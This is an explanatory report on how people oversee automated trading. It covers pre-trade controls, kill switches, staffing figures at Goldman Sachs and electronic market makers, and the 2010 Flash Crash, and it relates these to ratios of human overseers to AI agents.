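# How few people can oversee automated trading, and what that suggests about ratios of people to AI agents

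## How automated trading works and what its human overseers do

In automated trading, also called algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell financial assets. These programs, called trading algorithms, decide some or all of an order's timing, price, size or handling. Trading moved from shouted bids on exchange floors to point-and-click screens in the 1990s and to automated systems in the 2000s, according to FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a handbook from the futures industry's trade association. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as now an exception.

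People remain responsible for what trading programs do. They write and test the programs, set limits on them, watch them during the day and can shut them off. Every trading firm has to work out how many people this takes. One way to express the answer is the oversight ratio, which is the number of automated systems, or of their actions, per person responsible for supervising them. Companies that deploy AI agents (AI models that plan and take actions through software tools with little step-by-step instruction) now face the same question, which trading firms have had longer than most to work on.

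### One order from start to finish

Suppose a portfolio manager at a pension fund wants to buy 50,000 shares in one company. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the route such an order usually takes. It also traces 2.3 million such orders for US shares that 961 institutions sent to one large brokerage between 2012 and 2016.

The manager enters the order in an order management system, software that tracks the fund's holdings and cash. The software runs compliance checks and may merge the order with orders for the same share from the fund's other managers. A trader at the fund then picks a broker and one of the broker's algorithms, and sets a time window, a worst acceptable price and perhaps a ceiling on the order's share of market volume. The broker receives the parent order, which is the whole trade the fund wants. Before automation, a broker worked this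 order by hand, looking for sellers and judging how much of the fund's intention to reveal, but now the algorithm works it.

The algorithm cuts the parent order into child orders, small pieces that it sends to market over minutes or hours. One common type of algorithm aims at the volume-weighted average price by buying more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet, so the fund pays roughly the average price for the period. In Beason and Wahal's data, the average parent order was for $287,000 and ran for 84 minutes. The 2.3 million parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, about 130 each, or one every 39 seconds. A person could keep up that pace for a single client, but the brokerage firm took in some 1,800 parent orders on an average trading day. Around 400 would have been running at any moment, together sending about ten child orders a second.

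Before a child order leaves the firm, it passes through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can stop it. Software compares each order's size and price, and the number of messages the firm is sending, with preset limits. This can catch errors that a human broker might once have noticed, such as an extra zero in a quantity. ESMA expects firms to apply size limits to parent orders as well as child orders, and to keep a running total. Otherwise, an algorithm stuck in a loop could send a thousand small orders, each within its limit.

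The exchange's matching engine then matches the order with an opposing one, often taking the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest order. Two people used to agree on each trade on a trading floor or by telephone. The exchange also has circuit breakers, which can pause trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. The fund's order management system then receives confirmation of the completed trades and divides the shares among the fund's accounts by preset rules.

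Some firms trade without client orders. An electronic market maker's algorithms continuously quote prices at which the firm will buy and sell, and revise them as market data arrive. Nobody requests particular trades, so people exercise judgement mostly by designing the program and setting its limits.

### What "oversight" covers

"Oversight" covers four jobs: approving each decision, watching live and stepping in, setting limits and testing code beforehand, and reviewing afterwards. Automation has affected these jobs very differently.

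When brokers worked orders by hand, whoever sent an order had also judged it. Some firms still have a trader authorise orders, singly or in batches, before submission. ESMA still counts this as algorithmic trading if a program set the price, size or timing. Beyond a modest volume, people cannot approve every order. A hypothetical desk might have 3 people running 40 algorithms that send 2 million orders a day. At ten seconds per approval, it would need about 855 people doing nothing else through a trading day of six and a half hours.

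People still approve orders, but only the exceptions. Firms divide their pre-trade controls into hard blocks, which are limits the trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can override. An order far above a client's usual size might trigger a soft block, and the trader must then review it and either release or drop it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists as good practices that staff write down why they released the order and that a supervisor separately checks the reasons. ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if a trading desk can lift it on its own or get round it by splitting the order into smaller ones.

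Real-time monitoring means watching live orders and positions, through alerts or screens, so that someone can intervene. Software does most of the watching. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) recommends heartbeat signals, which a component emits at regular intervals and whose absence raises an alarm, and broader tools that detect excessive messaging or errant behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires alerts within five seconds of the event, and monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader. Whoever responds can cancel an order, stop one algorithm in one market, or use the kill switch, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops new ones. People still have a monitoring job, but a smaller one, because they mostly see events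 that a program has selected and few of the orders themselves.

Automation has increased the work people do before trading starts. They must decide every limit that the software enforces and test new code in ways that human brokers never did. The European Commission requires firms to set limits before launching an algorithm on how many instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build and the venues it may use. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch. Once a year, the firm must also test its systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

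Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examined ten trading firms, and its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) gives some idea of the work involved. Algorithms often needed approval from a wide range of departments. Firms sent small pilot trades to the live market and scrutinised the results. Many repeated the full review before using an algorithm in a new market, even if it had been used elsewhere for years. The FCA published no staff hours, so the case that this job has grown rests on the list of tasks.

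The nature of review after the event has changed less. Surveillance software searches the day's orders for signs of market manipulation and produces alerts by the next trading day, which people then investigate. At some of the ten firms, the FCA found that a small number of staff were responsible for handling a significant volume of alerts.

### How fast the machines and the people are

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people. The timings it reports, together with those in the European rules and the brokerage data, span many orders of magnitude.

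| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest algorithms respond to a change in the market | millionths or billionths of a second | Min and Borch |
| An alert reaches monitoring staff | 5 seconds at most | European Commission |
| Tyler Capital's staff assess a lost connection and use the kill switch | almost 30 minutes | Min and Borch |
| An average parent order runs its course | 84 minutes | Beason and Wahal |
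| Surveillance software flags possible manipulation | by the next trading day | European Commission |

An algorithm that reacts in ten microseconds could in principle react 500,000 times in the five seconds before an alert appears. No person can act in that time, so only automatic controls can contain the damage. The half hour at Tyler Capital is probably longer than an emergency response would take, because the fault had not affected trading; Min and Borch expect that most firms would respond much faster to a critical failure. But even a diagnosis that takes several minutes is very slow compared with the algorithm's reaction time.

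How fast a firm can lose money, and so how much time its staff have to react, depends partly on limits that they or their colleagues chose weeks earlier. Suppose a hard block stops an algorithm's position from growing beyond $5 million. If staff spend thirty minutes diagnosing a problem, the firm is exposed to a bad price move on at most $5 million. Without the block, the position can keep growing while they do this.

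### What to count

The invented desk has about 13 algorithms per person and about 667,000 orders per person per day. Both are correct oversight ratios, but the second is 50,000 times the first. If the desk's orders were child orders, in the same proportion to parent orders as in Beason and Wahal's data, they would come from about 15,000 parent orders, or about 5,000 per person.

Firms count their algorithms differently. ESMA complains that some treat trading across many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others claim to run thousands. If the desk used each of its 40 algorithms to trade 50 different shares and counted every pairing separately, it would go up to 2,000 strategies, or 667 per person, without any change in anyone's work.

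The people are hard to count too. The desk's three people might work at the same time, or each might cover a shift alone and watch all 40 algorithms. Independent risk staff also monitor the algorithms, and the programmers who built and tested the limits did part of the overseeing before the trading day began. Counting 2 risk officers and 10 programmers and testers along with the desk's 3 people lowers the ratio from 13 algorithms per person to fewer than 3. A better measure of workload would be how often something needs a person and how long each case takes, which depends heavily on how well the alerts pick out real faults.

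So even if a handful of people do oversee millions of trades, that may not be much evidence that anyone could catch a mistake.

### Three views of the human part

Hard limits built into trading systems check every order at machine speed without anyone watching, so one view is that they can replace human monitoring. FIA calls pre-trade controls the primary tools against system failures and errors, and suggests that a kill switch may ultimately be redundant where trader, broker and exchange all have adequate controls. But FIA represents the industry that would pay for extra staff, and it still encourages firms to build kill switches as a final backstop. Controls are also not always adequate. FINRA reports that some firms set their thresholds at unreasonable levels and some left certain types of order out of their checks altogether. A decade earlier, financial supervisors from ten countries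 and the European Union asked in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015) whether the risks of algorithmic trading had outpaced improvements in controls.

A more pessimistic view is that a few watchers are overseers in name only. Min and Borch argue that the fastest strategies leave little room for human intervention. They cite Paul Scharre, who wrote on autonomous weapons, for the point that people design, test and switch on such a system but are absent while it operates. Machine learning may make oversight harder. *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, by Borch and Min, describes deep neural networks, which some trading firms now use, as exceedingly difficult for people to understand and explain. Still, a person can stop a program without understanding it, and a fault that builds slowly leaves time to do so. The pessimists' case would be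 strongest where staff had warnings and either failed to act or acted after most of the harm was done.

The remaining view is that oversight staff have moved to other jobs and their numbers have not shrunk. The Senior Supervisors Group described part of this move, saying that traders can make an algorithm more or less aggressive within certain bounds, but the algorithm generates the orders. An essay in Limn lists development, testing, refinement and monitoring as work that people still do while machines increasingly carry out the trading. *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*, which draws on interviews with and observation of high-frequency traders, argues that the technology changes people's relation to the machines without making people irrelevant. These accounts are consistent with a belief in built-in limits, because someone has to set and test them. They do not show that staff numbers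 did not shrink, since they would still be true if two engineers replaced ten traders. That claim needs staff figures, preferably by job, from before and after a firm automated.

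## Staff numbers at Goldman Sachs and the electronic market makers

The best-known staff figure in automated trading comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Its cash equities desk in New York, which traded US shares, employed 600 traders in 2000 and two by early 2017. MIT Technology Review published these numbers in February 2017 and added that 200 computer engineers supported the automated programs that had taken over the rest of the work. The article reported on a talk given at Harvard the month before by Marty Chavez, then the bank's deputy chief financial officer and previously its chief information officer.

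On these numbers, the desk lost 99.7% of its traders. Including engineers, it went from 600 people to 202, a fall of about 66%. Goldman ended up with one engineer for every three traders who left. Chavez reported a similar ratio for currency trading, where the bank had consistently found that one engineer could replace four traders.

The desk's oversight ratio would be 101 times as large if only the 2 traders were counted instead of all 202 people. The right count could be somewhere in between, since some engineers may have watched the programs run while others only wrote them.

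### How solid the Goldman figures are

Nobody outside the bank seems to have checked these figures, or anyone to have disputed them in print. Both published accounts of the talk rely on what Chavez said, and they differ on what the 600 people did. MIT Technology Review describes traders who bought and sold shares on the orders of large clients. *An economy of algorithms* (2017), Harvard SEAS's own report of the event, quotes Chavez as speaking of "600 humans making markets in U.S. stocks" and of "two people and a lot of software" today. Market making uses the bank's own money, while filling client orders usually means finding somebody else to take the other side. A large bank's desk could do both. The Harvard report doesn't mention the 200 engineers.

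The difference affects who belongs in the count. Financial Advisor's *Wall Street's Big Banks Waging All-Out Technological Arms Race* reports that in 2000 Goldman spent billions of dollars on Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, which employed many market makers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. If the 600 included those people, part of the fall reflects the decline of the exchange floor, which affected every firm that worked there. But MIT Technology Review places the 600 at Goldman's headquarters, which suggests they were a separate group. Goldman also kept its electronic-trading unit in New Jersey, apart from its other operations, for more than a decade after the purchase. A count of the New York desk would leave out anyone who ran trading programs at that unit.

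Goldman's share-trading business employed more people than the two remaining traders. eFinancialCareers' *Two more MDs left Goldman's New York equities team* (2023) reports that the former head of American equity trading and two managing directors had left the same team, six years after the desk supposedly had two traders. MIT Technology Review's own article cites an estimate by the research firm Coalition that electronic trades brought in nearly 45% of revenue from cash equities trading. If Goldman was roughly typical, more than half of this revenue still came from trades in which people took a larger part, and two traders could hardly have handled all of those.

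The 66% fall is less certain than the 99.7% fall because it leaves out any engineers the desk had in 2000. If there were 50, the total went from 650 to 202, a fall of 69%. MIT Technology Review connects the 200 engineers with this desk's work but does not say whether they had other duties, such as work for other desks. If they spent half their time on other duties, the desk had the equivalent of 102 people left, a fall of 83% from 600.

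Chavez's count of 200 could also be too low. All of Goldman's trading desks fed data into a shared risk system called SecDB, according to Financial Advisor. The engineers who maintained it served the equities desk, but Chavez may not have counted them. Goldman had about 9,000 engineers, so adding 2% of them would nearly double his count.

The comparison also starts in 2000, when the desk was at its largest. A year later, US regulators ordered exchanges to quote prices in pennies instead of fractions, which reduced the profit on each trade. Goldman also cut traders in slow years. *Goldman Sachs Is Cutting More Trading Jobs* (Matthews, 2016) reports that the bank was dismissing about 10% of its fixed-income trading staff because clients were trading less. According to Business Insider's *Goldman Sachs has been firing traders again*, the bank then cut another 30 traders and salespeople in New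 York, some of them in equities, after a weak half-year. Some of the 598 jobs might have disappeared even without automation.

### What the 600 traders had been doing

The 600 did the trading themselves, whether they filled client orders or quoted prices. Making each decision also meant approving it, which is the first of the four oversight jobs. Few of them could have spent much time supervising programs, because programs had not yet taken over the work.

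The drop from 600 people to two shows how much manual trading disappeared from one desk, so it would be a mistake to conclude that two people now oversee what 600 used to oversee. To show that oversight shrank, one would need to know how many people watched Goldman's trading programs in 2000 and in 2017, and the bank has published neither number.

When 600 people handled the desk's orders, someone looked at each order and might notice that it made no sense. By 2017 the desk had lost much of this human review, and most orders probably went through only automatic checks before reaching the market. We can't tell from headcount whether this led to more or fewer errors, because people made mistakes as well as catching them.

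Job titles also make it harder to count the people who oversee automated trading. In Goldman Sachs' *Marty Chavez Podcast*, an interview from 2019, Chavez says the traditional roles of banker, salesperson and trader were breaking down. The bank employed data scientists called "strats", who built the pricing and risk models that traders used. PostTrade 360's *In securities, APIs are the new oil*, which summarises the interview, describes how the line between strats and traders gradually disappeared. A count of traders would leave out a strat who set an algorithm's limits in 2017 and stepped in when it went wrong.

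### Headcount and trading at four market makers

Goldman's figures describe a desk that went from manual to automated trading. Trading at the electronic market makers was already automated, so their staff numbers can show whether they needed more people as it grew.

There is enough public data on four firms to compare two different years. Flow Traders, an Amsterdam firm, deals mainly in exchange-traded products, which are funds and similar securities that investors buy and sell like shares. Its figures come from its *Annual Report 2016* and *Annual Report 2025*. Jane Street, a private American firm, disclosed its 2023 figures to investors during a debt deal, and The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024) reported them. Its 2025 figures come from Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026).

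Citadel Securities is also private. Its revenue figure comes from Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026), and its staff numbers come from an outside estimate in Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at Citadel Securities?* (2025). XTX Markets, a London firm, files accounts for its main British companies. Its revenue figure comes from Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*. Its earlier staff number comes from Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Posts 50% Profit Jump to £1.28 Billion on Trading Surge*, and its latest, from 2026, comes from the firm's website.

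| Firm | Years compared | Staff | Trading or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Traders | 2015 and 2025 | 268 to 635 (up 137%) | €603 billion to €1,940 billion of exchange-traded products a year (up 222%) |
| Jane Street | 2023 and 2025 | 2,631 to 3,500 (up 33%) | $10.6 billion to $39.6 billion of revenue (up 274%) |
| Citadel Securities | 2024 and 2025 | about 2,115 to 2,420 (up 14%) | $9.7 billion to $12.2 billion of revenue (up about 25%) |
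| XTX Markets | 2024 and 2025 (latest staff: 2026) | over 250 to 300 (up less than 20%) | £2.74 billion to £3.93 billion of revenue (up 43%) |

All four firms added staff between the years shown, but more slowly than their trading or revenue grew. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure and the years chosen.

Flow Traders has the longest record and the only one that measures trading directly. The value it traded per employee rose 36% over ten years, from €2.25 billion to €3.06 billion. That is about 3% a year, far less than one would expect from the Goldman figure. Rising prices probably explain part of the increase, because the same number of shares costs more after the market has gone up. The S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 16.4% in 2025 alone, according to the *Quarterly Report* (2025) from SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association.

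The growth in trading per employee also depends on the first year chosen. Flow Traders' staff grew by 27% in 2016 while its trading in these products rose by 6%, so trading per employee fell to €1.88 billion. It rose by 63% from 2016 to 2025, but by only 27% from the 2015 value first published in Flow Traders' *Annual Report 2015*. The firm later revised that value downwards.

In one recent period, from 2023 to 2025, Flow Traders' staff fell while its trading grew. The regional figures in its *Annual Report 2023* (2023) add up to 646 employees, 11 more than in 2025. Over the same period, the total value of everything it traded rose by 19%, from €5,648 billion to €6,702 billion. But 2023 was a quiet year, and the firm had traded slightly more in 2022 than it did in 2025. Growth has since picked up, and the firm traded €644 billion of exchange-traded products in the first quarter of 2026 (Flow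 Traders, 2026), about as much as in all of 2015.

Revenue is a worse guide than volume to how much automated trading each person can oversee, because revenue can rise without a matching rise in orders. Jane Street's revenue per employee rose from $4.0 million to $11.3 million in two years, but Bloomberg attributes part of the firm's profits to the rising value of its stakes in private companies, which doesn't require anyone to oversee an algorithm. Market makers can also earn more on each trade when prices swing widely, because they then leave a bigger gap between the prices at which they buy and sell.

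Flow Traders' net trading income rose 59%, from €304.7 million in 2015 to €485.8 million in 2025, while its staff more than doubled. Income per employee therefore fell by a third, even though the value traded per employee rose by a third. Revenue figures for the other three firms could be just as misleading about how much trading each employee handles, in either direction.

Citadel Securities' numbers cover only a year and combine two unrelated sources. They show its staff growing by 14%. SIFMA reports that an average of 18.6 billion US shares changed hands each day in the last quarter of 2025, 36.8% more than a year earlier. If Citadel Securities kept its share of that market, its stock trading grew more than twice as fast as its staff.

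XTX's figures are harder to interpret. Its website gives daily trading of $250 billion in 2026, the same figure Finance Magnates reported alongside the 2024 results. If that figure is current, daily trading per employee fell from about $1 billion to $833 million as the firm grew, but the round number may be out of date. The accounts give little information about staff numbers. McMurray, in *Pay at XTX Markets rose modestly for most employees*, found that only one of the three main companies disclosed its headcount, which rose from 113 to 127 in 2025. A separate research partnership publishes its accounts months later.

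Virtu Financial, a large New York market maker, had about 1,027 staff in February 2026, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with US regulators for 2025. Changes in its staff numbers over time show little about how many people its trading needs, because Virtu grew by buying two other firms, KCG in 2017 and ITG in 2019. Virtu says it can handle more transactions and enter new markets at little extra cost. It has a reason to tell investors this, but the claim is consistent with the other firms, where staff grew more slowly than trading.

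These headcounts also give very different oversight ratios from a trading desk's. Optiver, another Amsterdam market maker, reports more than 10 million trades a day and 2,233 full-time employees, or about 4,500 trades per employee. The hypothetical desk of three people had about 667,000 orders per person. The ratios differ partly because Optiver's total includes all staff, such as recruiters and lawyers, and partly because market makers send many orders that never become trades.

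### Where the new staff work

No regulator or trade association seems to publish a count of risk, compliance and technology staff across trading firms, or to track how that count changed as trading desks shrank. Individual firms have released a few figures, nearly all for engineers.

About a third of Goldman's employees were engineers in 2017. Three years later, a senior manager said that the bank's electronic equities business had five engineers for each salesperson and planned to hire more, as eFinancialCareers (2020) reported. Goldman needed to recruit hundreds of technologists to meet its ambitions for its trading division, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Rocked by Tech Tumult as Key Leaders Depart Trading Unit* (2020). At Flow Traders, over 40% of staff, or at least 254 people, worked in technology in 2025. Most of these figures are shares or ratios on a single date, so they show that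 technology departments are large but not how fast they grew.

There is much less evidence on risk and compliance staff. Virtu's filing attributes "the need for additional employee resources" to regulation but gives no number. The FCA found that a small number of people at some firms handle a large volume of surveillance alerts, which suggests that not all firms have expanded these teams much.

Some trading has also moved from banks to other firms. Revenue at trading firms outside the banks rose 45% in 2025 to $114 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). Banks' trading revenue was larger, at $260.7 billion, but Hedgeweek reports that it grew only 13% and that specialist firms were taking a greater share of several markets. A bank's staff numbers can fall because its own programs replaced its traders, or because clients now trade with a market maker that employs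 its own engineers and risk managers. In the second case, the fall is no evidence of how many people it takes to oversee a given amount of trading.

Recent reports on the electronic trading firms connect AI mainly with hiring. Machine-learning models need large clusters of specialised chips, and firms with more chips usually hire more machine-learning staff, according to McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* (October 2026). Jane Street's machine-learning team has grown enough to run separate internships for research and engineering. Optiver and Hudson River Trading, another market maker, are building AI laboratories. The data centres that house the chips also need hardware engineers. Flow Traders started a deep-learning programme in 2025 and hired AI specialists, but it was also building AI agents to reduce manual work across the firm, which could lower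 its need for staff later.

Clearer reports of job losses are about technology in general. When Goldman cut equities staff in 2020, a recruiter told eFinancialCareers that most of those leaving had skills that technologists were making obsolete. This is one person's opinion about one round of cuts, but it fits the earlier pattern of engineers replacing traders. It also suggests that when engineers took over work, the people who had done it often did not stay on. An engineer who takes over from a trader may be better at finding software faults but worse at noticing that a price looks wrong.

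### Did oversight move or shrink?

The staff figures support the view that oversight staff moved to other jobs and did not shrink in number. The traders Goldman lost had traded by hand, so few people stopped watching machines when they left. Some of the engineers who replaced them presumably wrote and tested the programs, and testing is a form of oversight. The market makers hired more people, even though their trading was already automated and they had a commercial reason to run with fewer.

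Virtu's description of its controls supports this argument. An operations team monitors its systems and network specialists monitor its connections to exchanges 24 hours a day, five days a week. Traders and risk managers monitor the trading models, and support and risk staff track customers' limits throughout the day. Some pre-trade controls lock a strategy when they detect a problem with it, and it can't trade again until someone resets it manually. If Virtu relied on hard limits alone, it would have little need for most of these people.

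Published headcounts rarely show how many employees watch live systems. Virtu describes several groups of watchers but doesn't say how large any of them is. Its description of the operations team would fit three people working eight-hour shifts, one each in North America, Asia and Europe, or 60 people with 20 on each shift. Virtu trades over 50,000 shares and related securities, so each person on shift would watch about 50,000 with the smaller team or about 2,500 with the larger one. Both team sizes are consistent with Virtu's total of 1,027 employees.

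Flow Traders assigns the continuous monitoring of its systems and trading controls to its trading, technology and operations departments. Technology alone has over 40% of the staff, so these departments employ hundreds of people, but a programmer there may never look at a live order. The recent hiring is even weaker evidence of how many people monitor trading, because many of the new employees train models or build data centres.

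Even if the number of overseers grew, it may have grown too slowly. Flow Traders had 4.4 employees for every €10 billion of exchange-traded products it traded in 2015 and 3.3 in 2025, a fall of 26%. If problems grew in proportion to trading and the same share of staff dealt with them, each of those people had about a third more to handle. If problems depend more on how often the firm changes its software or enters a new market, the value of its trades is a poor measure of the workload. Settling this would require a record of how many alerts needed a person and who was on duty to answer them, which annual reports do not include.

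## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, and recovered much of the loss before the market closed. Company annual reports rarely show who was watching automated trading on a given day, but after the Flash Crash, investigators asked the firms what they had done and why.

The SEC, which oversees US share trading, and the CFTC, which oversees US futures trading, ran the inquiry. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, describes teams of 20 or more people holding up to four long interviews a day. The regulators' joint report came out that September and remains the official account.

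### One large order, 2:32 to 2:45

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index and was worth about $55,000 that day. The market was already weak. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of orders to buy the E-mini had dropped 55%, from $6.0 billion to $2.7 billion, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company in Kansas City began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an algorithm. According to the official account, the algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The order took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year the same company had sold a similar amount over more than five hours, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time.

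Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms trade very fast and hold positions only briefly. From about 2:41 they resold heavily, often to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This reselling raised the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. Its formula did not distinguish between new buyers arriving and the same contracts changing hands again. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes.

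The fund's trader and broker had the best chance to intervene. They had 13 minutes, and cancelling the order or adding a price limit would have taken seconds. Instead, the algorithm ran until it had sold all 75,000 contracts, at about 2:51. Extra staff would have made little difference, because this was a single parent order and the company could easily have assigned one person to watch only that. A price limit would have protected the order even if nobody was watching.

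Other people had less reason to act, because the usual indicators looked healthy. Berman reports that the number of orders close to the current price stayed stable for most of the afternoon. The gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as prices fell. But buy orders further from the current price were disappearing. Buy orders totaled about 100,000 contracts in the morning, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and only about 1,000 some four minutes later. Someone tracking that total would have had hours of warning that the market was getting fragile, though not that it would break at 2:45.

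### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the E-mini dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. CME Group, which runs the contract's exchange, attributes this last drop to the sale of only 1,100 contracts by several participants. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from 0.25 to 6.5 points. An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic then halted trading for five seconds.

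Stop Logic protects the market against chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. IFM (2011), a study from an educational body for the futures industry, describes the function as a way to keep these orders from trading at extreme prices. When the E-mini reopened at 2:45:33, the gap was back to 0.25 points, and the price then rose more than 40 points.

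Nobody at the exchange could have judged the fall and got permission to stop the market in half a second. Staff also could not have asked customers to hold back, because more than 250 firms were trading the contract through some 9,000 user IDs. The automatic pause stopped all of them at once. The difficult decision was how large a fall should stop trading, and people had made it long before that afternoon.

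Five seconds is also too short for people at the trading firms to work out what has gone wrong. The official account records that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, but it doesn't attribute this to human decisions made in those seconds. The pause probably broke the loop in which one program's sales set off another's, and gave buy orders time to collect. Investors who thought the price too low could then buy over the following minutes. Since this happened only once, it's possible that buyers would have returned at 2:45:33 anyway, but the timing makes that unlikely.

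### How the safeguards worsened the fall in shares

The pause did not protect the share market. According to Berman, the most extreme share prices occurred while the E-mini was already recovering. Firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had withdrawn, many because their own safeguards had worked as intended.

When prices fell quickly, many firms reached their limits on positions and losses at about the same time, and their systems stopped trading. Staff then had to decide whether to resume. They told Berman's colleagues that they could not tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data were wrong. They couldn't trade safely on wrong data, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade if the prices were real. According to the official account, some feared that a catastrophe had happened and they hadn't yet heard about it.

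These people had minutes rather than milliseconds to exercise judgement. For most firms, the cautious choice was to trade less or stop. The combined effect was visible in the shares of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, which were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, and then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. Berman calculates that $25 million from buyers across the entire market would have absorbed the selling at the 23% discount.

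Some firms tried to replace their programs with people. According to the official account, they had to limit themselves to a few of their usual securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could not keep up. This is some of the most direct evidence from the day about staff numbers. A team large enough to monitor trading programs can be far too small to take over from them. For example, if one trader can quote prices by hand in 20 shares, a team of ten can cover only 200, even if it could comfortably monitor 5,000 while the programs were running.

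With the real buyers gone, some sell orders reached "stub quotes", prices as low as a penny that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote, without expecting anyone to trade at them. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $40 to one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the close, but an investor who had sold at a 50% loss had no such remedy. Over the same 20 minutes, 98% of the shares traded changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

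Late data added to the confusion. For more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds or more late, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). The exchange also sold a faster private feed, which was only about 0.008 seconds late. Min and Borch explain that many firms compared the two feeds to check their data, and that these firms' systems automatically stopped trading when the feeds disagreed.

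Each of these precautions was sensible for the firm that took it. A firm that stops buying when its data look wrong avoids a possible loss, and if it is the only one to stop, its withdrawal has little effect on the market. When dozens stop together, prices fall further, and the fall pushes other firms past their limits. Min and Borch therefore see the crash as an example of what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident, one that arises from interactions among the parts of a complex system.

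*From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies the Swiss Cheese Model from aviation safety, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. The model fits the missing price limit on the fund's order. It fits the firms' withdrawal less well, because their loss limits and data checks worked, and made the crash worse because so many firms had similar ones. Another layer of the same kind might have led firms to withdraw sooner.

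The futures pause stopped everyone in that market at the same moment and ended at a fixed time, whereas each firm chose when to start and end its own pause. As a result of the firms' separate pauses, anyone still trading faced a market with hardly any buyers. Berman compares this to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits.

### The floor specialists

A few people were still trading by hand on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Specialists there had traditionally been obliged to buy when a share was falling and sell when it was rising, even at a loss. Min and Borch cite research by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that the specialists who remained in 2010 curbed some of the turmoil.

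Prices partly support this. The New York exchange said that Procter & Gamble never traded below $56 on its floor that afternoon, while on Nasdaq, an all-electronic exchange, it fell to $39.37. But the specialists also had help from a rule that briefly suspended automatic trading in a share when its price moved too far, which gave people time to find buyers. Other exchanges kept trading, and many orders went to them instead. The New York price may have held up partly because the most desperate selling took place elsewhere.

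The specialists' advantage may have come more from their duty to stay in the market than from their judgement. Electronic market makers have weaker duties. Min and Borch found that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. An Amsterdam exchange had the same rule and also excused them during extreme volatility, when traders need them most. A stricter duty could apply to algorithms as well as people, but it would conflict with a firm's need to shut down a program it believes is faulty.

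### The dispute over causes

The official account begins with the fund's order. An obvious objection is that the algorithm sold more than half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising, which is hard to explain if its selling had pushed the market down. Berman answers that the order did its damage indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes, and that the pause interrupted this process.

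High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In a 2017 study of the E-mini, Kirilenko and colleagues used records of individual accounts to compare 6 May with the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These firms had never been willing to hold large positions for long, so they could not absorb a large sale on 6 May. In a post for an LSE blog, the same economists called for mechanisms to prevent such crashes. Their result clears the firms of starting the fall, but it also suggests that anyone supervising the firms' programs would have seen them behaving normally.

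In the share market, Berman found that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume, about the same share as on other days. They accepted about as many offers from other traders as they made. Their trading dropped off considerably after 2:45 p.m.

Researchers also disagree about how much the late data mattered. The regulators concluded that pauses caused by data checks did not play a dominant role, and Berman adds that most of the firms providing buy and sell offers traded on the fast private feeds. Aldrich and colleagues argued in 2017 that the data problem was a critical part of the event. MacKenzie's work helps explain how a slow feed could affect fast traders, since they used it to check the feed they traded on. That makes the argument plausible for shares, but late data can't explain the first fall in the E-mini, most of which happened before the delays began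 at 2:44.

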